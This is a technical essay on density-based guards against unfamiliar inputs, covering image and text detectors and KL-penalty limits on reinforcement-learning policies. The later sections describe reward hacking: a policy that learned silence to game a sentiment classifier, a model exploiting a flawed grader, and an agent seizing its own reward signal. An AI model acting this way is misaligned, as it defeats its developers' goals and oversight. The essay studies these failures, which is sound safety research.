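A density guard may assign its highest likelihoods to inputs that contain almost nothing. For example, the Glow model of CIFAR-10 gave a uniformly grey image a far higher likelihood than real photographs. A covered lens or a failed sensor can produce a similar image. The guard would then give that image a very high likelihood and let it through, and the classifier would have to label it. This prediction about deployed cameras is inferred from laboratory images, but it is easy to check.

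Ahmed and Courville found a milder version with a simple density model, a mixture of three Gaussians fitted to single pixel values in each colour channel of CIFAR-10. It detected most of the usual OOD datasets almost perfectly but did poorly on cropped pictures of indoor and outdoor scenes, with an average precision of 58%. Most of these crops were patches of uniform colour and texture. Measuring edge strength in each picture, which involves no density model, raised the average precision to about 87.5%.

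Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, trained a network to predict how a fluid moves and a diffusion model to judge whether each prediction was reliable. When the diffusion model scored only the fluid's starting state, flows built from sine waves got the highest likelihoods of the six families tested, but the network's predictions for them had large errors. In one example the error was 0.451, compared with 0.012 to 0.037 for examples from four families that the network handled well. Sine waves are smooth, so simplicity probably explains the high likelihoods, although the experiment did not test this.

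### Familiar inputs refused

The same score also rejected many flows that the network predicted well. Raonić and colleagues counted a decision as correct if the detector accepted a prediction with a small error or rejected one with a large error. The input-only likelihood was correct for 40% of the test inputs, worse than a coin toss. It accepted bad predictions for another 19% and rejected good ones for the remaining 41%, so a scientist who relied on it would have discarded many usable predictions. Most of the rejected flows were probably the rougher, more detailed ones, but we can't confirm that from these totals.

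A correct overall false-alarm rate can hide this kind of harm. In the example with 980 legitimate inputs, suppose that 98 are unusually complex and score one standard deviation worse on average than the rest. A threshold that rejects 5% of all legitimate inputs then rejects about 20% of the complex ones (20 inputs) and 3% of the others (29 inputs). About two-fifths of the false alarms therefore fall on a tenth of the legitimate inputs. In a hospital, the complex inputs might be scans of patients with implants or several conditions at once. An engineer could measure the difference by calculating the false-alarm rate separately for each group.

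In road scenes, a change of surroundings can also cause false alarms. Blum and colleagues tested detectors developed for ordinary city streets on pictures of housing areas, industrial areas and car parks, taken with the same camera setup. Most methods performed much worse on these pictures. The researchers attribute this partly to the small size of the objects and partly to false alarms on scenes that merely looked different.

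### Passing the wrong test

A detector can have all of these faults and still get excellent benchmark results. Ahmed and Courville's three-Gaussian model had an average precision between 97% and nearly 100% on four of the five standard OOD datasets they tried. When they held out each CIFAR-10 class in turn, its average precision was 11.17%. Guessing would score about 10%, since one test image in ten belongs to the held-out class.

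Results on the medical benchmark are similarly split. Many of the detectors Cao and colleagues tested were adequate at detecting unrelated pictures and, for X-rays and eye images, badly taken ones. A hospital can use such a detector to reject photographs uploaded by mistake. But if the hospital tested it only on such mistakes, it might wrongly conclude that the detector would also notice a disease missing from the training data.

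Even a test built for the right application can mislead. Blum and colleagues fitted RealNVP flows to the internal features of a segmentation network and used the likelihoods to find unfamiliar objects in street scenes. They pasted the objects into the pictures in three of their four test sets, while the last has real objects on real roads. In the table, average precision summarises what share of flagged pixels are anomalous as the threshold varies. The last column is the share of ordinary pixels that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the anomalous ones.

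| Test set | Average precision, guessing | Average precision, flow | Ordinary pixels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted objects from a standard collection | 2.5% | 62.1% | 17.4% |
| Pasted objects from the web, March 2019 | 2.6% | 78.9% | 9.3% |
| Pasted objects from the web, June 2019 | 2.8% | 41.9% | 47.1% |
| Real road hazards | 0.3% | 4.3% | 47.2% |

Between March and June, the researchers improved how they blended the pasted objects into the scene, for instance by adding motion blur. They take the drop in performance as a sign that the detector is sensitive to visual appearance, but the June set also used new objects, which may account for some of the drop.

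*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) tested the same kind of feature density and counted whole obstacles instead of pixels. On one collection of road obstacles, under the most lenient of three matching rules, the detector missed 646 of about 1,710 obstacles and raised 1,873 false detections. On a second collection, of small obstacles, it missed 1,010 of about 1,200 and raised 12,421 false detections. Testing only on the first collection would have given little warning of the second result.

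### Scoring the prediction together with the input

Raonić and colleagues propose a better guard for scientific models. Their "certificate" is the joint likelihood of the input and the network's prediction, which splits into two parts:

$$\log p(x, y_{\text{pred}}) = \log p(x) + \log p(y_{\text{pred}} \mid x)$$

The score combines the ordinary input likelihood with a measure of how plausible the prediction is for that input, so a familiar-looking flow with an implausible prediction can still get a low score. The diffusion model learns from pairs of inputs and correct answers, but it doesn't need the correct answer for a new input.

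The argument for expecting small errors where the joint likelihood is high has three steps:

1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the network's average error on data like its training data. By Markov's inequality, the error exceeds $\varepsilon^\alpha$ with a probability of at most $\varepsilon^{1-\alpha}$, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For example, if the average error is 0.01, at most a tenth of the errors exceed 0.1.
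2. If the density is never above 1, the error multiplied by the density also stays below $\varepsilon^\alpha$ at least that often.
3. Dividing by the density and taking logarithms gives
$$\log(\text{error}) \leq \alpha\log\varepsilon - \log p(x,y)$$
and if the density changes smoothly with $y$, the prediction can stand in for the unknown correct answer.

This argument is weaker than the word "certificate" suggests. A density can exceed 1, as the first section explained. More seriously, the probability in the first step applies only to data like the training data, so the bound need not hold for an input from a new source, which is where a user needs it. Raonić and colleagues call the relation heuristic and rely on experiments to support it.

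The experimental results are good. The last column of the table gives the share of bad predictions that the detector accepted, which is the miss rate at its actual threshold.

| Task | Score | Correct decisions | Bad predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow | input only | 40% | 52% |
| Fluid flow | joint | 95% | 2% |
| Waves | joint | 86% | 13% |
| Humidity forecasts | joint | 96% | 5% |
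| Brain tumour outlines | joint | 74% | 25% |

The humidity network was trained on data from South America. The joint score accepted most forecasts for that region, but flagged most for Australia and Oceania and all for Africa and Asia. The tumour network was trained on aggressive tumours, then tested on outlining both aggressive and less aggressive ones, partly from a different type of scan. In that test, which used only 20 brains, the detector still accepted a quarter of the bad outlines.

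Raonić and colleagues also tested the score on CIFAR-10, keeping only 10% of the truck images for training, so trucks were rare but not unseen. The classifier was least accurate on trucks, and their joint likelihood was low. Accuracy and joint likelihood were also low for cats, which had their full share of training images. The score therefore tracks how reliable the classifier is on a class, which is arguably what a user wants but is different from detecting new categories.

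Much of the effect comes from the classifier's uncertainty. The diffusion model receives the label as an extra image channel, and each pixel of that channel is a random draw from the classifier's probabilities. If the classifier splits its probability between "truck" and "automobile", the channel becomes noisy and the likelihood falls. When Raonić and colleagues filled the channel with the single most probable label instead, the relation between likelihood and accuracy disappeared, and SVHN house numbers again scored higher than CIFAR-10 photographs. The two sets had overlapped with the noisy channel. When the classifier is confidently wrong, the channel has little noise, so the error can be detected only if the mismatch between label and picture lowers the likelihood. Raonić and colleagues report that this happened for some confidently mislabelled trucks, but it might happen less reliably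 in a model trained without trucks.

### What to require before relying on a threshold

The first requirement is the hold-out-class test, repeated with several categories because results vary widely between them. When Ahmed and Courville scored CIFAR-10 images by the classifier's confidence, average precision ranged from 14% for automobiles to 49% for deer. The surroundings in an image can also reveal its category. Ringneck snakes, for example, are usually photographed in someone's hand. The final test should use different categories from those used to tune the detector. Blum and colleagues collected new objects from the web every three months so that nobody could tune a detector to them.

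The test should report the miss rate at the threshold the system will use, along with the false-alarm rate for each important group of legitimate inputs. It also needs enough unseen inputs. If a detector catches all 20 in a test, its true miss rate could still be almost 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 unseen inputs with no misses, and more if they come from only a few categories and resemble one another.

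Testing a density threshold with simple inputs takes almost no effort. An engineer can feed the system a black frame, a uniformly grey one, a badly blurred picture and a crop of plain background, and see whether any get through to the classifier. Passing these tests is no evidence of security against an attacker, who may find inputs that get through more easily than these accidental ones.

The last requirement is a second safeguard that fails on different inputs. The classifier's confidence in its label is the obvious candidate but a weak one. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95% of legitimate images, and confidence-based scores also accepted over 60% of the OOD images on average. Confidence does even worse on closely related species. On Ahmed and Courville's six kinds of spider, it had an average precision of 21%, compared with 17% for guessing.

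Adding a density guard to a confidence check can make matters worse. Suppose the confidence check catches 8 of the 20 unseen inputs and wrongly refuses 49 legitimate ones. If the density scores of seen and unseen inputs overlap completely and the two checks err independently, using both catches 8.6 unseen inputs on average and wrongly refuses 96 legitimate ones. Li and colleagues found that adding a feature-based score to a confidence score helped with some networks on textures but gave no clear advantage on wildlife photographs or new ImageNet classes. Both scores depend on the same features, so they can miss the same inputs.

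DenseHybrid is a more successful combination. Grcić and colleagues cite over-generalisation as their reason for not relying on $p(x)$ alone. They paste objects from another collection into street scenes and train a network to give these objects a low density $\hat p(x)$, which they leave unnormalised. A second output learns the probability that a pixel belongs to a pasted object. The anomaly score combines the two:

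$$s(x) = \ln P(\text{outlier}\mid x) - \ln \hat p(x)$$

On real road hazards in the validation set, the second output alone had an average precision of 42.9%, the density alone 60.5%, and the combination 63.8%. The density alone came within 3.3 points of the combination, so density can be useful in a guard when training includes suitable examples to reject. On the Fishyscapes test set of real hazards, the full system reached 43.9%, compared with 4.7% for the best of the earlier feature densities.

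The detector's errors still lowered segmentation accuracy. In simulated street scenes, Grcić and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of anomalous pixels. They scored the match between labelled and true regions as their overlap divided by their combined area. The average score for the known classes was 63.0% with no anomalies to consider and 45.8% once they counted the detector's misses and false alarms.

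A person can also regularly check a random sample of the inputs that the guard admitted, which requires no additional model. If 19 of 950 admitted inputs are unseen, a random sample of 100 has about an 88% chance of including at least one. Such checks are too slow to stop a car from hitting an obstacle, but a species survey or a laboratory could still use them to correct its records.

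## Density limits on agents and language models

Developers use probability models to restrain a system's own behaviour as well as to screen a classifier's inputs. They train a model to predict trusted behaviour, usually that of people, and penalise the system for departing from it. They hope that the model will assign low probability to behaviour nobody demonstrated, just as density-based detectors are meant to assign low probability to unfamiliar images. The penalty would then be large enough to deter such behaviour.

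### The price of an unfamiliar action

In reinforcement learning, a policy $\pi$ gives each possible action a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities to earn more reward $r$. The reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want, so a policy may find ways to score highly that defeat its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. A common countermeasure is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$$

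where $\rho$ is the model of trusted behaviour and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a language model, $a$ is a whole reply and $\rho$ is usually the same model before reinforcement learning. The average runs over the policy's own actions, the reverse of maximum-likelihood training, so the penalty is infinite if the policy ever does something that has zero probability under $\rho$.

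Trained models rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models usually leave some probability on every token (a word or part of a word), although the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small. Suppose an action has probability $2^{-10}$ (about one in a thousand) under $\rho$. A policy that always takes it has a divergence from $\rho$ of $\log_2(1/2^{-10}) = 10$ bits. A policy that takes it half the time and otherwise follows $\rho$ has a divergence of about 4 bits. These values are the same whether the action is a rare but legitimate choice or something no trusted person has ever done.

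Whether 10 bits is enough depends on the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best policy under this objective is the reference model reweighted by reward. With the divergence in bits, it is

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \rho(a)\,2^{\,r(a)/\lambda}$$

The best policy takes the action above about half the time if it earns $10\lambda$ more reward than everything else, and 99.9% of the time if it earns $20\lambda$ more. *GARDO* (2025), a paper about image generators, points out that when two outputs are equally probable under $\rho$, only their rewards determine which one the policy favors. Overlapping likelihoods therefore remove the protection here too.

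If trusted people would never take the action, the policy's divergence from their actual behaviour is infinite, even though its divergence from the model is only 10 bits. Ordinary training hardly discourages the model from assigning probability $2^{-10}$ to an action that people never take, because doing so worsens its fit by only 0.0014 bits, by the formula for spilled probability in an earlier section.

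### Why a careful imitator leaves room for simple behaviour

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this gap becomes dangerous when the policy is good at finding reward. Their argument has four steps:

1. In a new situation, a careful imitator must leave some probability on actions the demonstrators would never take, because its data don't rule them out.
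2. Reinforcement learning can find these actions and make them the policy's normal behaviour.
3. Strategies that earn nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions, roughly "work out what earns the most reward and do that".
4. A careful imitator should be especially reluctant to rule out behaviour with a short description.

They prove a version of this for Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. It averages the predictions of all possible programs, and a program $n$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-n}$. Let $\xi$ be this predictor after it has observed the demonstrators, and let $K(\cdot)$ be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in bits. Suppose an event $E$ happens for the first time. Then for any value $v$ below the maximum achievable reward, some policy earns more than $v$ and satisfies

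$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) \leq \Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d \ \text{ bits}$$

Here $U$ is the rule that adds up the reward, $d$ is a small constant, and $v\,\xi$ is the product of $v$ and the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far. In outline, the proof is:

1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrators. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts the actions of a reward-seeking policy.
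2. The variant is at most $\Delta$ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the original.
3. Until $E$ happens the two programs agree, so no amount of data can change their relative weight.
4. After $E$, at least a share $2^{-\Delta}$ of the predictor's probability follows the reward-seeking policy. Imitating that policy therefore costs at most $\Delta$ bits in total, however long it continues.

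If $\Delta$ were 100, a budget of 100 bits would be enough for such behaviour to last a day or a century. More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that high reward is harmful, and give the example of an agent that takes control of its own reward signal. Nobody can calculate $\Delta$ for a real system, so a developer can't use the theorem to check whether a particular budget is too loose. But Cohen and colleagues also prove that a common alternative, limiting the total variation distance, is worse. Under that limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise reward, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people.

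### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. The policy wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. The policy's design limited its total divergence from the reference model, which was also Mixtral, to 10 or 20 nats (14 or 29 bits) per conversation.

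With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so many of these rewards fitted into a 256-token conversation. The first few silences used up much of the budget. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of it. With 10 nats, the policy did the same less consistently. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, chose the original Mixtral's conversations over the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of comparisons, and over the 10-nat policy's in 84.7%.

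Cohen and colleagues also made the conversations longer without increasing the budget. The average divergence per token fell, but the share of silent turns stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. They advise developers to watch the total divergence, since a low average can hide one early switch to a completely different pattern.

A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to a student, so they infer that the policy is further from real behaviour than from the model. This is plausible, but they didn't check Mixtral's training data, and web pages may well contain transcripts with missing lines. They also acknowledge that the experiment didn't test the third step of the argument, because silence is simple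 for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

The similarity to house numbers is an analogy. An image model can encode a flat picture in few bits, and a Solomonoff predictor can encode a simple rule in few bits, but neither result is evidence for the other. House numbers score higher than the training photographs, whereas silence was improbable at first and training found it anyway. A limit on a policy can therefore fail even when unseen behavior doesn't score higher than familiar behavior, because the policy needs only one exception that stays within the limit, and training searches for it.

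A strong enough KL penalty restrains a policy. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a language model trained without a penalty exploited a flawed grader in 49.8% of cases under one type of prompt. A strong penalty suppressed this behavior, but it also removed most of the benefit of training, leaving accuracy within three points of the untrained model's. Some developers now omit the penalty, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

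### Asking for help and measuring violations

As a better reference model, Cohen and colleagues propose a "pessimistic" imitator from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It keeps a set $\mathcal{M}^\alpha$ of the most plausible explanations of the demonstrators' behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

$$\nu_\alpha(a) = \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\alpha}\nu(a)$$

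For example, if one explanation gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator takes the lower value for each action, 0.6 and 0.1. The remaining 0.3 is the probability of asking a person for help. If the set contains the correct explanation, no action gets more probability than the demonstrators would give it. A KL limit relative to this imitator is then at least as strict as one relative to the demonstrators, and giving any probability to something they would never do makes the KL divergence infinite. The correct explanation stays in the set with high probability if it was among the initial candidates and $\alpha$, which controls the size of the set, is small enough. The probability of asking for help tends to zero over time.

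Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator in practice. One substitute is the minimum over several trained networks, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse it where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the plausible explanations. The Glow ensemble that failed on house numbers supports their caution, because an error that all the networks share also appears in their minimum. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) also combines several models. Its algorithm either produces an output or abstains, with a risk comparable to that of the safest models in the group, but it works only if those safe models overlap in what they produce.

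A different approach starts from how often the reference model itself misbehaves. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit the ratio $\pi(a)/\rho(a)$ to at most $B$ for every action. If $\ell(a)$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}\,\ell(a)\right] \leq B\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[\ell]$$

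If the reference model breaks a rule in 0.1% of cases and the ratio limit $B$ is 10, the new policy breaks it in at most 1%. The ratio limit is much stricter than a KL limit. Raising an action's probability from $2^{-20}$ to $2^{-4}$ adds only 0.9 bits of KL divergence, but the probability ratio is 65,536.

The true violation rate is unknown, so Prinster and colleagues set the limit using a sample of the reference model's recorded actions and correct for the sample's size. They prove that the expected violation rate then stays below the user's chosen tolerance, provided that certain stability conditions hold and the environment doesn't change. The method doesn't depend on unfamiliar conduct being improbable. It is better suited to tasks where some violations are tolerable than to ones where a single violation would be a disaster. In molecule design, for example, a tolerable violation might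 be proposing a molecule that turns out to be impossible to make.

### Staying near familiar states

Density limits have worked better for controlling machines. A controller often plans with a learned model of how a machine responds, and this model is reliable only near its training data. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) therefore restricts the planner to combinations of state $s$ and action $a$ that have high density $P(s,a)$ in the training data.

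A plain threshold can lead the controller into a trap. Suppose it requires a density of at least 0.1, and two actions have densities of 0.3 and 0.2. After the first, no available action has a density above 0.001. After the second, the controller can keep to actions with a density of 0.2 forever. The threshold allows both. A Lyapunov density model instead scores an action by the least familiar point on the best path that follows it:

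$$G(s_0,a_0) = \min_{a_1,a_2,\ldots}\;\max_{t\geq 0}\;-\log P(s_t,a_t)$$

The first action now counts as having a density of 0.001, and the controller rejects it. If $G$ is exact and at most $-\log c$, the controller can keep the density at or above $c$ indefinitely. Kang and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for a learned $G$, but it assumes the learned log-density is accurate to within a fixed error. The image experiments cast doubt on that assumption for photographs.

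In simulations of a hopping robot, a lunar lander and a patient's blood glucose, planners without a limit rarely succeeded. Both a plain density threshold and a limit based on disagreement between models improved the results, and the Lyapunov density model did best on all three tasks. The threshold still needed tuning, because the robot fell over when the threshold was loose and stood still when it was very strict.

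These results are encouraging because a planner, like a reward-seeking policy, searches for errors in its model and exploits them. The results may be largely due to the tasks having few variables, like the tabular data on which density detectors usually work. They also concern a different kind of safety, since Kang and colleagues wanted to keep predictions reliable and did not test whether people would approve of the resulting behavior.

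### Perplexity and unfamiliar text

Density detectors for text usually score a passage by its perplexity, the exponentiated average negative log-likelihood per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

If a language model assigns four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the average negative log-probability is 2 bits per token and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A density-based detector treats text with high perplexity as unfamiliar.

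Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on one kind of text and tested whether perplexity could detect another. They compared it with the confidence of a classifier trained on the same data. The figures are AUROCs:

| Fine-tuned on | Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five news categories | 36 other news categories | 0.602 | 0.789 |
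| Four encyclopedia categories | Ten other categories | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Reviews of businesses | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Sentence pairs for a logic task | Pairs with a phrase repeated five times | 0.196 | 0.516 |
| Sentence pairs for a logic task | Pairs that differ by an antonym | 0.045 | 0.553 |

Perplexity is very good at detecting a change of domain but poor at detecting new topics from the same source. By the same calculation as for images, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch only about 10% of articles from the unseen news categories. The last two rows show strong inversion. Repeated wording is easy to predict, much like the flat areas of a picture, so here a measurement supports the parallel with images.

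For summaries and translations, researchers often measure the perplexity of the model's output, which can be low even when the input is strange because it measures how predictable the output is given that input. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested a summariser trained on BBC articles. It sometimes responded to CNN articles with the stock sentence "All images are copyrighted", for example. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the AUROC of output perplexity was 0.424, so the unfamiliar articles tended to get the lower perplexities. For a translation model, the AUROC ranged from 0.343 on computing texts to 0.657 on the Koran.

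Newer results are similar. In *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026), output perplexity scored 0.417 on the same pair of news sources and 0.529 on a wider range of newspapers. The paper's detector, which uses the model's internal features for each input token, scored 0.975 and 0.985. Earlier feature-based detectors averaged the features over all tokens, which can hide an anomaly. For example, a familiar text whose two tokens have features (1, 1) and (−1, −1) has the same average as an unfamiliar text whose tokens have features (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

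Perplexity measures a kind of familiarity. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that the perplexities of the language model OLMo correlate strongly with how often short sequences of words occur in its training data. But an article on a new topic can consist almost entirely of common phrases, so its perplexity may still be low. Perplexity can also be a poor predictor of how well a model will do a task. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) reports an experiment in which lower perplexity went with better performance on familiar data as training progressed, with a correlation of −0.94. On unfamiliar data, however, the most accurate version of the model had one of the highest perplexities.

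### What counts as unseen after broad pretraining

The 36 news categories in the experiment by Arora and colleagues were missing only from the fine-tuning data. GPT-2's pretraining data presumably covered most of them. Researchers find it hard to name any category that is certainly new to a model trained on a large part of the web. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, calls the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data "ill-defined" and considers definitions based on unseen categories inadequate.

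Recent text can also be familiar to a model. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) tested language models on clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. A model with 14 billion parameters answered 67% of about 530,000 older clues correctly, and did almost as well on clues written after its training data ended. Most of the facts behind the newer clues were presumably already known before then.

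One solution is to define "unseen" relative to the fine-tuning data. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) divide a text's likelihood under the pretrained model by its likelihood under the fine-tuned one, and treat a high ratio as a sign of unfamiliar text. The ratio with a general Glow model uses the same idea. With internet newsgroup posts as the familiar data and short film reviews as the unfamiliar data, the ratio had an AUROC of 1.000 and the plain likelihood 0.008. The plain likelihood nearly always ranked the reviews as more familiar, probably mostly because they are shorter. The likelihoods were not averaged over tokens, and a shorter text has fewer factors below 1. The test is also easy, because the two sources are very different.

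Another solution is to control all of the model's training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) proposes training a small model from scratch on simple machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then testing it on stories with typos. The typos are then almost certainly new to the model, which can't be assumed for a general-purpose model.

Density limits on an agent's behaviour face the same difficulty. Pretraining text includes crime reports, novels and arguments, so a model trained on it must give some probability to conduct its developers would never want. Fine-tuning on trusted people's actions makes such conduct less likely, but developers can't assume it was absent from the model's training data.
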